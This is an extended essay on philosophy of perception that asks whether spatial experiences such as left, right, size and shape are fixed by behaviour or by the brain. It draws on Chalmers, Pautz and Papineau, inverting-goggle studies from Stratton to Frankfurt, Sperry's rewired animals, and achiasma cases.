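Chalmers thinks it is overwhelmingly plausible that neither man is under an illusion and that their experiences are exactly alike. If so, absolute size isn't directly presented in experience. The length each man experiences as one metre is whatever length normally causes that kind of experience in him, which for Doubled Oscar is two metres.

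As with left and right, temporary illusions of size are possible. If your body, your bed and your house doubled in size overnight, you would notice nothing until you looked outside and your car seemed to have shrunk by half. But this illusion depends on a mismatch between you and the car, and Doubled Earth has no such mismatch. Cutter discusses a similar planet and suggests that we experience only relative size, such as how big a stick is compared with our bodies.

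Relativity and quantum mechanics rule out an exact copy of a person at twice the size, but Chalmers thinks approximate cases are enough. People of quite different sizes can have similar brains and similar experiences, and we don't suppose tall people or short people must be under an illusion about size.

### Squares and rectangles

Shape is harder. Chalmers takes another case from the philosopher Susan Hurley, who introduced El Greco World in 1998. Everything there is stretched to twice its length in one fixed direction, and the laws of motion are adjusted so that events unfold as they do here. We can picture it as a film that someone has stretched sideways. When a square block turns on Earth, its counterpart starts as a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. Its sides become equal halfway through the quarter turn and then become unequal again the other way. (Chalmers calls the halfway shape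 a square, but stretching a tilted square gives a diamond without right angles.)

Max, on Earth, sees a square. Twin Max sees what we would call a rectangle and says, "That's square." Thompson argues that Twin Max is not mistaken, and Chalmers agrees. Many people are tempted to say that he is mistaken, even if they don't think Doubled Oscar is. They would probably say the same about a child raised with devices that compressed everything in one direction for every sense and every movement.

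Chalmers supports this verdict with special relativity. An object moving past us at about 0.87 times the speed of light is, by our measurements, half its usual length in the direction of travel. Lorentz Earth is a copy of our planet that moves past us at this speed. Albert, on our Earth, looks at a square. His counterpart on Lorentz Earth looks at an object that we would measure as a rectangle with one side twice as long as the other. But measured from Lorentz Earth, Albert and his square have contracted. Under relativity, neither planet's measurements are more correct than the other's, so it would be very strange if exactly one of the two men were under an illusion.

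An opponent could reasonably reply that both men's objects are square when measured by someone at rest beside them. Perhaps squarish experiences always represent this "rest-squareness", on both planets, in which case shape could still be directly presented. Chalmers answers that we don't use the word "square" in this way. Physicists say that a fast-moving stick gets shorter, not that it only appears to. And if a square object flew past and looked rectangular, the reply would imply that our experience of it was an illusion.

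He then imagines a physics with a true state of rest, in which Lorentz Earth is at rest and our planet is moving. He predicts that if we discovered we lived in such a universe, we would distinguish "absolute" squares from ordinary ones and go on calling our tiles square, rather than say that nothing on Earth had ever been square. He thinks people on El Greco World would be entitled to do the same.

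The argument is weakest where it moves from the relativistic cases back to El Greco World. In the relativistic cases, each object is square when measured by someone at rest beside it. The objects on El Greco World are not square, at least by our rulers, but the local rulers stretch when someone turns them, so measuring with them always gives equal sides.

Someone could instead say that Twin Max sees accurately because his experience is rectanglish and not squarish. His experience would then, strangely, not match his behaviour, since he treats the sides as equal in everything he does and says.

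The functionalist verdict is harder to apply to shape, for two reasons. First, squarish and rectanglish experiences seem to differ in character, as experiences of red and green do, whereas leftish and rightish experiences may differ only in being opposites. Second, mirroring a table top preserves all its lengths and angles, and doubling its size preserves its angles and proportions, but stretching it in one direction can change its angles and proportions. So in Newtonian physics, a square and a rectangle differ intrinsically in a way that left and right gloves don't if relationism is true.

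Chalmers allows that squarish experiences may directly present an Edenic squareness that nothing in our world has, a concession he doesn't make for left and right. These experiences also represent ordinary squareness, the property that normally causes them, and he thinks this is what matters for whether someone sees correctly.

### Is roundness part of what an experience is?

These verdicts assume that we can describe what an experience is like separately from what it represents. The philosophers Adam Pautz and David Papineau disagree about whether this is possible for spatial experience.

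In *An Argument Against Papineau's Qualitative View of Sensory Experience*, Pautz claims that a correct definition of what it is to experience an orange moving to the right must include spatial terms such as "round" and "moving to the right", just as a definition of the Japanese flag must mention a round red area. He calls this the *spatial claim*. If having the experience were simply being in a certain neural state, we could define it by the types of neuron involved and by when, how strongly and in what direction they fire, without using "round" or "moving to the right". Pautz concludes that the experience is something more than a neural state, even if the neural state is enough to produce it.

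His target is the *qualitative view*, which Papineau (2023) summarises in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*. On this view, experiences are inner states with no essential connection to anything beyond the person. They represent the world only in the way that the sentence "Elvis once visited Paris" does. The same marks could have meant something else or nothing at all, and an experience likewise represents a round thing only because round things normally accompany it.

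Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, accepts that this conflicts with common sense but questions how much weight common sense deserves here. When you see an orange to the left of a box, it may seem obvious that one part of your experience is itself to the left of another. It is much less obvious that, if the box is further away than the orange, one part of your experience is further away from you than the other. The moon also looks larger near the horizon than overhead, yet a coin at arm's length that just covers it in one position will cover it in the other. So we can't explain why the moon looks larger by saying that it takes up a larger part of your experience.

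These examples count against the idea that experiences themselves have shapes and positions. Pautz doesn't need this idea, since he claims only that the experience must *represent* something round. Papineau replies that Pautz's view is equally surprising, because roundness is not in the experience on that view either.

Pautz raises a difficulty for his own view that the brain determines experience. On this view, an exact copy of your brain that formed by chance in empty space would also have the orange experience, and by the spatial claim it would represent something round. But it would never have interacted with anything round, so no physical relation would connect it to roundness. In *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, Pautz says it looks arbitrary that a pattern of firing should represent roundness and not some other shape. He accepts that representing a shape in experience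 is a relation we can't reduce to anything physical, although brain states give rise to it. Papineau calls this "explanatorily empty" and would rather give up the spatial claim.

Pautz's main evidence that the brain determines experience comes from colour and from senses other than sight. Blue looks more like purple than like green. This similarity matches the patterns of activity that the colours produce in one visual area of the brain, but not the way blue, purple and green surfaces reflect light. Research on smell, taste and hearing gives similar results. Pautz extends the conclusion to space because a single account of all experience would be simpler. This is reasonable, but it supports claims about left and right only indirectly. Pautz recognises that the opposing view looks most attractive for space, since it is natural to think that we represent roundness because our visual systems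 respond to round things.

Papineau and Pautz don't discuss crossed nerves, but their views have different consequences for Nora. If a ball on the left puts her in the brain state that a ball on the right produces in Tom, both views imply that her experience is reversed. Papineau can say that it is accurate anyway, since in her this state is correlated with things on the left. On Pautz's view, the state represents the ball as on the right wherever it occurs, so Nora is mistaken unless nobody's experience is accurate. Pautz is open to that possibility, and in a later reply (2024) mentions Cutter's worry that it would make practically everything we believe false.

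Cutter's planet also raises a problem for Pautz's example. If Twin's experience is just like yours when her orange moves to what we call the left, the definition of an accurate experience can't include "moving to the right." It can still include "round," because the mirror image of something round is also round. A defender of the spatial claim could therefore keep it for shape and drop it for direction.

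### What accuracy leaves open

Left-right functionalism is a theory of what leftish experiences represent, not of what makes an experience leftish. Someone can accept it and still believe that the character of an experience depends on individual neurons, on functional organisation or on something nonphysical. Chalmers, for example, uses causes outside the head to explain what an experience represents, but he thinks the brain's organisation determines what it is like.

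If left-right functionalism is true, Nora would see correctly whichever way the ball looked to her. Whether a ball on her left gives her leftish or rightish experiences, those experiences represent the left, and she reaches out with the correct hand. Her lifetime of accurate perception and successful catches is therefore compatible with either spatial layout, so someone who thinks her experience is reversed doesn't have to explain away her success. But this success gives no reason to think her experience is reversed, since we would expect the same if the ball looked to her exactly as it looks to Tom.

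## What do people see after weeks of wearing inverting or reversing goggles?

Nobody has crossed all of a person's sensory and motor nerves, but since the 1890s psychologists have reversed people's vision with goggles. The lenses, prisms or mirrors in the goggles change where the light from each object lands on the retina. The wearer's hearing, touch, balance and muscles stay the same, so at first she reaches the wrong way for a cup. After a week or two, she may be riding a bicycle. She is the closest human case to a person who behaves normally even though things may still look reversed to her.

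Nora's brain never had to adjust because her motor nerves cross as well, but a goggle wearer's brain has to. In the earlier notation, the goggles change the wearer's behaviour from m·f·s to m·f·R·s. To restore the old behaviour, the brain has to replace the core f with f·R, so that the two reversals cancel. If the old core was nearly equivariant, f·R is almost the same as R·f. For movements guided by sight alone, the brain could therefore undo the reversal close to the eyes, close to the muscles or anywhere in between. We couldn't tell where by watching the wearer reach for cups, but the location might make a great difference to how the cups look to her.

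Goggles also differ in what they reverse. A mirror mounted above or below the eyes swaps top and bottom, and a suitable prism swaps left and right. A pair of lenses in a tube rotates the whole image 180 degrees, which swaps both. Only left-right goggles resemble Nora's case, but much of the best-known evidence comes from the other two kinds.

### Stratton's eight days

George Stratton, a psychologist at the University of California, built the first inverting goggles. *The world is upside down* (Sachse, Beermann and colleagues, 2017) describes lenses in a short tube that gave one eye a narrow view of the world, rotated 180 degrees. Stratton wore the device for 87 hours in all and covered his eyes at night. At first, tables and chairs seemed to hang in the air, and taps seemed to drip upwards.

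Stratton wrote in the diary published in *Vision Without Inversion of the Retinal Image* (1897) that by the seventh day he felt more at home in the scene than ever before. When he walked into his bedroom and saw the bed, he automatically thought of the windows as being where they would now appear. He rarely moved a hand in the wrong direction, though he often moved it too far or not far enough.

Whether the scene looked upright depended on where he felt his body to be. As long as he vividly felt his body in the position that matched his new view, everything looked right side up. If the old feeling of his body came back, he still judged which way was up by the scene, and he seemed to be looking at it from an upside-down body. Sitting still tended to bring the old feeling back. Walking or rocking in his chair removed all of it except some faint sensations in his back.

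The parts of his body that he couldn't see were slowest to join the new arrangement. When he ate, the sight of approaching food made his mouth seem to be on the same side of his line of sight as his legs now appeared to be, but when the food touched his lips, he felt his mouth in its old place again. Once, after repeatedly swinging his arms through the place where he used to feel his shoulders, he felt his shoulders and back in positions that matched the new view, but his head seemed to be buried in them almost up to the ears.

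Left and right also took longer to adapt to than up and down. Stratton explained this by the symmetry of the body. He never mistook his foot for his hand, so every mistake about up and down was obvious. But he often mistook one hand for the other, because an image of his right hand passes fairly well for his left. The old feeling of left and right could therefore persist alongside his new view for much longer. If he was correct, the symmetry that lets philosophers imagine a hidden left-right reversal also makes people slower to adapt to a real one.

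He mostly heard sounds coming from where he saw their sources. The fire seemed to sputter where he saw it, and when he tapped his chair with a pencil, the sound came from the visible pencil. If the source was out of sight, he usually heard the sound on its original side, presumably because his ears still received it as before. In 1928 the psychologist Paul Thomas Young reversed hearing instead of sight, using a *pseudophone*, a device that carries the sound arriving at each side of the head to the opposite ear. With his eyes shut, Young heard sounds on the wrong side, and practice did not correct this. When he could see what was making a sound, it often seemed to come from there. So sight can change where a sound seems to come from without changing how the listener locates sounds in the dark.

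### What did Stratton think had changed?

Stratton thought that wearers learn new associations between touch and sight, and that neither sense turns over to match the other. He thought each place on the skin and each place in the visual field has its own "local sign", a distinctive quality that marks sensations from that place. Suppose a touch with sign *a* has always come with a sight with sign *m*, and a touch with sign *b* with a sight with sign *n*, so that *a* comes to suggest *m* and *b* to suggest *n*. The lenses now pair *a* with *n* and *b* with *m*. For a while *a* still suggests *m*, so the wearer feels an object in one place and sees it in another. After enough practice, *a* suggests *n* and *b* suggests *m*, and the two senses agree again.

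On this theory, seeing upright is nothing more than harmony between sight and the other senses. Some things we see can be upside down relative to others, but Stratton held that everything we see, considered by itself, can't be upside down. Berkeley had said something similar about the picture in the eye. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask whether the scene looked upright to Stratton on the eighth day apart from how it fitted with his body.

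This makes it misleading to say, as the popular story does, that Stratton's vision flipped over after a week. It also leaves a question open, because a wearer whose sight and touch agree perfectly could still notice that things don't look the way she remembers. Stratton noticed something similar when he took the lenses off. He recognised the old arrangement immediately but found it bewildering for several hours, though he says things hardly felt upside down.

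### The Innsbruck experiments

Theodor Erismann and his student Ivo Kohler led the largest series of goggle studies, at the University of Innsbruck. Sachse and colleagues trace the series to the philosopher Oscar Kraus, who asked whether we necessarily see things as in front of us. Kraus wanted to know whether a person who used mirrors to view what was behind her would eventually see it as behind her. The group later studied goggles that swapped top and bottom or left and right, and wearers went to the cinema, visited taverns and went on ski tours in them.

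Sachse and colleagues describe three typical phases with upside-down goggles. For about three days, the world looked upside down. A wearer would hold a cup the wrong way up for someone to fill, or lift his feet to step over a ceiling lamp. By the fifth day, things that looked upside down could suddenly look upright when he traced their shapes with his hands. From the sixth day on, he always saw things upright and behaved correctly. When he took the goggles off, the world looked upside down again for a few minutes.

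Adapting to left-right goggles seems to have taken longer. Gilinsky (1981), in *Reorganization of Perception*, quotes Kohler's description of a man trying to walk along the middle of a path. Each time he drifted to one side, his correction took him further off, so he zigzagged onto the grass. Wearers did better when they told themselves to do the opposite of what their eyes suggested and to walk towards whatever they wanted to avoid. After two or three weeks they walked and reached almost faultlessly, but, according to Kohler, what they saw was still reversed. He says that "correct seeing" always came later.

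The middle stage of this sequence is weaker evidence than it looks against the claim that behaviour fixes spatial layout, because the wearers' behaviour had not fully recovered. They could get about like other people, but they also told Kohler that things looked reversed, which other people don't do. This stage doesn't count against the architecture claim either, because the wearers' brains had learned something that other people's brains hadn't. If Kohler's observation is accurate, it does show that being able to walk and reach correctly is not enough to fix how things look.

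His best-known report describes a wearer of left-right goggles whose vision had begun to adapt. The wearer saw cars driving on the correct side of the road, where he also heard their engines, but their number plates were still in mirror writing. If the brain had simply flipped the whole picture, the writing would have turned round too. Either the wearer's spatial experience changed piece by piece, or the cars looked the same as before and he "saw" them on the correct side because he related them to his body differently.

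### Four men in Frankfurt

In the 1990s, David Linden and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt repeated these experiments with better tests. One man wore prisms that rotated the image 180 degrees, as Stratton's lenses did. Three others wore a mirror that flipped it only top to bottom, like the early Innsbruck goggles. All four wore the devices for six to ten days, with blindfolds at night and someone watching over them around the clock.

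Their movements recovered quickly. By the third day they could walk without a stick, and in the second half of the experiment they could ride a bicycle and find their way through a crowded department store. Finer work remained slow, and copying objects made from toy bricks still took about twice as long at the end as it had at the start. None of the four said that his vision had become upright or that what he saw matched how his body felt, even when he explored things by touch. Sometimes they felt that they themselves were upside down, much as Stratton had.

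Linden and colleagues also tested the men with discs shaded from light to dark. A disc that is lighter at the top normally looks like a bump, because we assume that light comes from above, and the same disc turned upside down looks like a hollow. Through the goggles, bumps should look like hollows unless the brain turns the image back before it works out the shape. Three of the men saw the bumps as hollows throughout. The fourth man's answers became ambiguous from the fifth day, when about three quarters of them fitted the normal orientation.

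In another test, the men had to decide as fast as they could whether a string of words was a proper phrase. The goggles inverted ordinary print, and the men got faster at reading it. But as long as they wore the goggles, they read inverted print faster, because the goggles turned it the usual way round. Brain scans also recorded which parts of the early visual areas responded as a chequered wedge rotated around the visual field. Between 64.5 and 86 percent of the map in these areas matched the earlier scans, whereas almost none would have matched if the map had turned over. Linden and colleagues attribute the mismatch to ordinary variation between scans.

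This is strong evidence that the brain does not turn the image back at an early stage, but weaker evidence that things still looked upside down. The shading test depends on which way up the disc is on the retina, not on which way is up in the room. If you bend over and look at a shaded disc between your legs, the bump may become a hollow without the room seeming to have turned over. A wearer could therefore see the room as upright and still fail the test. We would also expect slow reading from someone who has read print in only one retinal orientation since childhood. The scans don't show whether things looked upside down either because, as Descartes argued, we can't infer how things look from the orientation of a map in the brain alone.

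The men's own statements are therefore the most direct evidence that their vision stayed inverted. Three of the four were among the researchers who published the experiment, and they knew why the result mattered. But Stratton also studied only himself, and he had a theory of upright vision. The older studies also support upright vision less than their reputation suggests. Linden and colleagues count five classic experiments and find reports of upright vision of some kind in only two. They describe the Innsbruck mirror wearers' image as ambiguous, with objects looking upright or upside down depending on the context, and they describe no lasting return to normal. This conflicts with the three distinct phases that Sachse and colleagues report.

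### Sight, felt position or skill

There are three main explanations of how wearers recover. The first is that vision changes, so a cup that looked to be on the right comes to look to be on the left again. The second is that vision stays the same and the wearer's sense of where her limbs are changes to match it. The psychologist Charles Harris developed this explanation in *Perceptual adaptation to inverted, reversed, and displaced vision* (1965). If a wearer's left hand looks to be on the right, she eventually feels it there too, so she reaches for the cup with the hand that feels closer to it. The third is that neither sight nor felt position changes, and the wearer just learns new movements and gets better at working out where things really are.

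All three can explain why she picks up the cup correctly while wearing the goggles, but they make different predictions about what happens if she can't use her hands, can't use her eyes, or takes the goggles off.

| What changes | How things look through the goggles when she keeps still | Movements with her eyes covered | First sight without the goggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | normal again | normal | things look reversed |
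| Felt position of the limbs | still reversed | limbs feel as if they are in the wrong place, and movements may go the wrong way | things look normal, but limbs feel out of place |
| Skill and judgement | still reversed | mostly normal, apart from stray new habits | things look normal, but she may make wrong movements |

Harris and Harris ran an experiment that tests the second column. Eight people doodled and drew pictures while looking at their writing hand through a fixed prism that exchanged left and right. Each had four 15-minute sessions, during which they saw no letters or numbers. After each session the experimenter blocked their view and called out letters and numbers for them to write. They wrote many backwards, and sometimes they wrote one the right way round and thought it was backwards.

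A change in how the hand's movement felt would explain both results. While looking through the prism, the participants had to move their hand left to draw a line that appeared to go right. After an hour of this, a leftward movement might feel like a rightward one, so a backward letter would feel normal and a normal letter would feel backward. A change in vision wouldn't explain the results, because the participants couldn't see what they were writing. Deliberately reversing their movements wouldn't either, because they had no reason to keep doing so when they weren't looking through the prism.

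Stratton's theory can also explain the result. Perhaps the movement felt the same as before but now called up a mental image of a line going the other way, and the writers judged their letters by the image. This seems hard to distinguish from a change in the feeling itself, since people who write with their eyes covered probably picture the letters. The experiment also involved only one hand and an hour of practice, so it doesn't show that a whole body would come to feel reversed after a month.

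Kaoru Sekiyama and colleagues (2000) had four people wear left-right reversing prisms for more than a month and occasionally judge whether a picture showed a left or right hand. People usually do this by imagining their own hand in the position shown. After about a month, the wearers had acquired a new way of matching seen hands to their own, and they could still use the old one. This fits an explanation based on the body better than one in which the visual scene flips back. But because the wearers could use both ways, the change seems more like learning an additional skill than like having one's hands change places.

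The after-effects of the goggles are mixed evidence on whether vision itself changed. In his first hours without the lenses, Stratton walked into chairs while trying to avoid them, stepped up almost a foot too far from the stairs, and hesitated over which hand to use for a door handle. He made no clear mistakes about where his limbs were, although he was surprised to see his hands enter his view from below. These effects fit a change in skill and expectation. The men in Frankfurt felt dizzy for about half an hour and had no other trouble. But the Innsbruck wearers are supposed to have seen the world upside down for a few minutes, which we would expect only if vision had changed.

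Gilinsky suggests that a theory by the physiologist Jerzy Konorski might explain why after-effects are so short. On this theory, learning to do the opposite of an old habit suppresses the old connections in the brain, rather than converting them, and builds new ones alongside. When the goggles come off, the old connections are still there and soon take over again. If so, even a genuine change in how things looked could disappear within minutes, so a short after-effect isn't a sign that little had changed.

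### Can vision itself change?

Harris's explanation assumes that vision resists change, and some of the evidence supports him. Prisms bend light of different colours by different amounts, which can make coloured surfaces appear at false distances. Gilinsky reports that the Innsbruck wearers never adapted to this effect.

However, another kind of depth perception did change. Goggles that reverse the picture in each eye separately also reverse *binocular disparity*, the small differences between the two pictures that help us judge depth, so what should look nearer looks further away. *Adaptation to the Reversal of Binocular Depth Cues* (Shimojo and Nakajima, 1981) describes an observer who wore such goggles for nine days, after which the usual relation between disparity and depth had reversed. Researchers had long assumed that this relation depended on a rigid mechanism. A change in the felt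 position of the limbs can't easily explain the reversal, because disparity is a difference between the two eyes' pictures.

The result comes from a single observer and concerns depth rather than left and right. Still, it undermines the general claim that vision is too rigid to adapt. It also fits the idea that spatial experience changes piece by piece, since with the same goggles, a wearer's perception of which surfaces are near could correct itself while print still looked back to front.

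There is also some evidence of change in the brain. Each half of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, normally responds to the opposite half of the visual field. Yoichi Sugita (1996) fitted monkeys with left-right reversing prisms. After six weeks, 43 of the 119 cells he recorded in this area responded to both halves. Sachse and colleagues describe this as a transfer of activity to the opposite side of the brain. But these cells lacked the usual preference for a line's tilt or direction of movement, so Linden and colleagues took the change for a loss of function rather than a correction of the visual map. Monkeys can't tell us whether anything looked different, and nobody has shown that these cells helped them see where things were.

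### Does mastering the goggles change how things look?

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed in 2001 that seeing is a way of exploring the world. On their *sensorimotor theory*, seeing consists in using practical knowledge of how your sensations would change if you moved. For example, seeing a lamp as stationary consists in knowing that its image would shift one way across your retina if you moved your eyes left, and the other way if you moved them right. The brain doesn't need to build a steady inner picture of the lamp. Susan Hurley, who invented El Greco World, defended the related view that the character of experience depends on the whole loop from sensation to movement and back.

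O'Regan and Noë also deny that the brain has to turn the retinal image the right way up. Goggles matter to their theory because putting them on changes the relation between a person's movements and her sensations, so her old practical knowledge is wrong. The theory seems to imply that things will look strange until she masters the new relation, and normal after that.

Some of Stratton's observations are what we would expect. In his first days with the lenses, the whole scene appeared to swing whenever he moved his head. He got used to this, and when he took the lenses off, the swinging came back strongly. It weakened noticeably within an hour but was still slightly present the next morning. He knew the room was not moving, so this wasn't a mistake of judgement. The room looked stable to him only when his view of it changed with his movements in the way he had learned to expect.

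The swinging scene may have a simpler explanation, however. When we turn our heads, a reflex turns our eyes the opposite way and keeps the picture on the retina steady. Left-right reversing goggles quickly change the strength of this reflex. After the goggles come off, the reflex is wrong for ordinary vision, so the picture slides across the retina until the reflex recovers. The scene might then seem to swing because the image really is moving, which would tell us little about how practical knowledge affects experience. The same could have happened to Stratton, because his lenses gave the picture a half turn, which also reverses left and right.

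The theory's prediction about left and right is less clear than it seems, because goggles change only some of the relations between movement and sensation. Suppose a lamp is on the wearer's left and left-right goggles make it appear on her right. If she keeps her head still and turns her eyes to the right, she will look straight at the lamp, as she would if it really were on the right. But if she turns her head to the right, the goggles turn with it, and the lamp slides further from the centre of her view. To face the lamp, she has to turn her head to the left. So the goggles change the rule for her head movements but not for her eye movements. Practice doesn't change this, because the goggles are fixed to her head.

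A wearer who had mastered everything would therefore know two sets of rules, one that places the lamp on her right and one that places it on her left. If these rules determine how things look, her experience should be divided in some way rather than simply return to normal. This could explain the cars and the number plates. We keep track of traffic by turning our heads and moving our bodies, and the wearer relearns those rules. We read a number plate mostly by moving our eyes, and those rules never change, so the writing still looks reversed.

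Degenaar (2014), in *Through the inverting glass*, draws a similar lesson from wearing left-right reversing goggles himself. In his view, people ask whether a wearer's vision stays inverted or returns to normal because of the metaphor of a "visual image" that must be one way round or the other. He argues that the goggles create a conflict within spatial vision itself, and that a more detailed account of which experiences go with which movements can resolve the dispute. His approach is the most promising way to reconcile the conflicting reports, because different wearers may have been describing different parts of their experience. But his evidence is one philosopher's description of his own experience, and he already had a theory to fit it into.

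### Klein's criticism

Supporters of the sensorimotor theory often appeal to Kohler. They claim that his goggle wearers' vision returned to normal at the same time as their skills, as we would expect if skill and experience were two aspects of one thing. Klein (2007), in *Kicking the Kohler habit*, argues that Kohler's work doesn't show this. He adds that, according to the Frankfurt results, vision doesn't return to normal when the theory predicts, if it does so at all. He concludes that the evidence counts against *enactivism*, the wider family of views on which perceiving is something we do and not something that happens inside us.

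The passages that Gilinsky quotes support him on the first point. Kohler says that walking and reaching became almost faultless while vision was still reversed, and calls this a correction of behaviour and not yet of perception. He thought the two were connected, with correct behaviour a "stepping stone" to correct seeing, which implies that behaviour was corrected first. If skill constituted the experience, there shouldn't be a period when a person has one without the other.

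Defenders of the theory can answer that the wearers hadn't regained all their skills. The men in Frankfurt were still slow at building with bricks and reading ordinary print, so perhaps their vision would have turned back after another month in goggles. This is a fair point, since the experiment lasted ten days at most. But someone who can cycle through a town in goggles has already mastered a great deal. Unless defenders specify in advance which skills matter for which aspects of experience, they can always point to a skill that the wearer still lacks.

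A second answer is that Klein's argument assumes vision turns back in a single event, which must happen at a certain time. If spatial experience has many parts and each depends on its own movements, as Degenaar's approach suggests, some parts should recover early, some late and some never. This answer is better because we can test it. Letters that a wearer practises tracing with her finger should begin to look normal before letters she only reads, and things she can explore only with her eyes should stay reversed. The Innsbruck reports of objects that turned upright when the wearer touched them fit this. The Frankfurt findings count against it, because touching things never brought what the men saw into line with how their bodies felt.

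O'Regan and Noë also describe their account as a general framework for research on vision, which can't be tested directly in the ordinary way. The Frankfurt results may therefore not count against the framework, but then Kohler's results can't support it either.

Even if the theory is correct, we can't use it to work out how a ball on Nora's left looks to her until we decide how to describe her movements. If she turns her head to the left, the ball moves towards the centre of her view, exactly as it does for Tom. On this description, she has mastered the same rules as Tom, so the ball should look the same to both of them. But we could also describe the rules in terms of the commands her brain sends and the signals it receives. The command that turns Nora's head to the left is the one that turns Tom's to the right, so these rules are the ones that Tom follows for a ball on his right. The first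 description suits a long-arm functionalist and the second suits a short-arm one. We can't use goggles to choose between them, because a wearer has to unlearn old rules on either description, and Nora never had any to unlearn.

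## What happens when nerves or brain maps are connected differently?

Goggles don't change the wearer's nerves, but some animals and people have unusual nerve pathways, either because an experimenter redirected the nerves or because they grew differently before birth. Signals from one side of the scene may then arrive in a part of the brain that normally handles the other side. The muscles usually keep their ordinary connections, so these cases have only half of Nora's crossing. If the rest of the brain stayed the same, the animal or person would reach in the wrong direction, as a new goggle wearer does.

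### Animals that never adjust

In the 1940s, the neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of newts and frogs by 180 degrees, which has much the same effect as wearing Stratton's lenses. When Sperry held a lure above one of these frogs, it lunged downwards. In some animals he also cut the optic nerve, which regrows in amphibians. The fibres returned to their original places in the brain, and the animals made the same mistakes. Sperry's animals never learned to correct themselves, whereas Stratton rarely moved a hand in the wrong direction by his seventh day.

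In another experiment, Sperry joined each of a frog's optic nerves to the wrong side of its brain. The frog then reacted to things in front of one eye as if they were in front of the other, so it struck to the right at a lure on its left. We would expect this mistake from a roughly symmetrical core if its sensory connections were swapped between sides but its motor connections were left alone.

Sperry did something similar with touch in rats. He connected the skin of one hind foot to nerves that had served the other. When he gave that foot a mild shock, the rat pulled back the opposite one. A rat with a sore on the rewired foot held up and licked the healthy foot.

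Sperry could only infer what his animals experienced. A frog's strike may come from a simple circuit that has little to do with how things look to the frog, if it has visual experience at all. The rat's licking of the wrong foot is better evidence of experience, because it is more than a quick reflex and suggests that the rat felt the pain in the healthy foot. The experiments do show that some brains can't undo a crossing, however much practice they get.

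### Two halves of the scene in one place

Human brains can cope with a similar crossing if it is there from the start. Normally, the fibres from the half of each retina nearer the nose cross at a junction called the optic chiasm and the other fibres stay on their own side, so each side of the brain receives signals from the opposite half of the scene. In people with *achiasma*, the fibres don't cross, and each eye sends all its signals to its own side of the brain. The condition is very rare. *Clinical features and imaging characteristics in achiasmia* reports that most publications describe a single patient and none describes more than nine.

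*Plasticity and Stability of the Visual System in Human Achiasma* (Hoffmann, Kaule and colleagues, 2012) reports brain scans of two men with achiasma. One of them looked at flickering chequered patterns with only his right eye. Patterns in the left half of his view activated his right visual cortex, as they normally would. Patterns in the right half also activated the right visual cortex, and each location in that half shared a patch of cortex with its mirror image in the left half. *Superimposed Hemifields in Primary Visual Cortex of Achiasmic Individuals* (Sinha and Meng, 2012) compares this to folding the visual world along its midline and laying it on the cortex.

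This made little difference to the men's lives. Both could read and play sports, and the man in the first scan was 20 when doctors discovered his condition by chance. In a test of eye movements, he looked in the correct direction for all 24 targets, 12 on each side. However, neither man could judge depth by comparing the images from his two eyes, and both had involuntary eye movements.

Such a man's right eye has the sensory half of Nora's crossing for everything on his right. If he looks straight ahead with his left eye closed, a lamp six degrees to his right activates the part of his cortex where Tom's brain would receive signals from a lamp six degrees to the left. When he switches eyes, the lamp activates the other side of his brain, the same side as in Tom.

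If the location of activity in the visual cortex determined where things seem to be, the lamp would appear to jump to the other side whenever he changed eyes. He could notice this because, unlike Nora, he can compare the two views within seconds. Hoffmann and colleagues showed the second man patterns on either side of his view, in one or both eyes, and found no confusion between left and right.

The tests measured what the men could do, and nobody asked them to describe in detail how things looked. The tests don't show whether a man with achiasma sees everything reversed compared with Tom, because a complete reversal would keep the two sides distinct and would not make the lamp jump. The shared patches also lie in the earlier visual areas, so someone could still claim that place matters in a later map, where left and right may occupy their usual positions.

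### How the two halves stay apart

A patch of cortex in a brain scan contains a huge number of cells, so the patch can respond to two places even if no single cell in it responds to both. Sinha and Meng explain that if every cell that responded to a place on the left responded equally to its mirror image on the right, later stages of the brain could not recover which side the signal came from. The man would then confuse left and right.

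They also suggest how the cells become specialised. Brain cells tend to strengthen connections that are active at the same time. In an ordinary brain, signals from the two eyes about the same place usually rise and fall together, so many cells come to respond to both eyes. In achiasma, the fibres that meet in one patch carry signals from opposite sides of the scene and are rarely active together, so each cell should come to respond to only one side.

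Bao, Purington and Tjan (2015), in *Using an achiasmic human visual system to quantify the relationship*, found strong evidence for this in a 24-year-old man. They asked him to detect a faint striped patch while a bright chequerboard flickered at its mirror-image position. The chequerboard activated the same part of his cortex as the patch, but it interfered with detection no more than a chequerboard that activated a different part.

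In another test, he had to name a letter that appeared for 150 milliseconds at the edge of his view. Four other shapes around the letter made this very difficult, as they do for most people. When the four shapes appeared around the mirror-image position instead, he did as well as when the letter appeared alone.

Bao and colleagues also used the fact that brain cells respond less to a pattern after long exposure to it. After the man had seen stripes in one place for some time, his brain's response to the same stripes was weak there but strong at the mirror-image place. The two groups of cells therefore seem to work independently, although they lie side by side. The man also read avidly, which would be very hard if words on the left of the page masked those on the right.

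So the left and right halves of the scene can share a place in the brain without seeming to be in the same place, as long as different cells respond to them and those cells have different effects. (In Sugita's monkeys with reversing prisms, by contrast, single cells came to respond to both halves.)

The same kind of wiring error can have different results in the cortex. In albinism, too many optic nerve fibres cross at the chiasm. *BOLD Contrast Response Characteristics of Aberrant Voxels* reports that the two halves of the scene partly overlap in the cortex, to a degree that varies between people. Hoffmann and colleagues describe three outcomes in animals with albinism. Some develop a single continuous map that includes the stray signals, and others have an overlap like that in people. In the rest, the cortex suppresses the stray signals, so the animals don't respond to things in that part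 of their view.

### Seeing both sides with one hemisphere

In a more extreme case, the right half of a German girl's brain stopped developing before the seventh week of pregnancy. Lars Muckli, Marcus Naumer and Wolf Singer scanned her when she was ten. Their abstract, which Modha (2009) reproduces in *Bilateral visual field maps in a patient with only one hemisphere*, describes maps of both halves of the scene in her remaining left hemisphere. In the first visual area, the two maps overlap. In parts of the next two areas, the left half of the scene occupies small separate islands.

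The girl sees with one eye, and according to the University of Glasgow, where Muckli worked, she has almost perfect vision on both sides. She went to an ordinary school and roller-skated, despite a slight weakness on her left side. Her doctors discovered the missing hemisphere only when she was three, after she had seizures. The researchers think the chemical signals that normally guide some optic fibres to the right hemisphere were absent, so those fibres grew into the left one.

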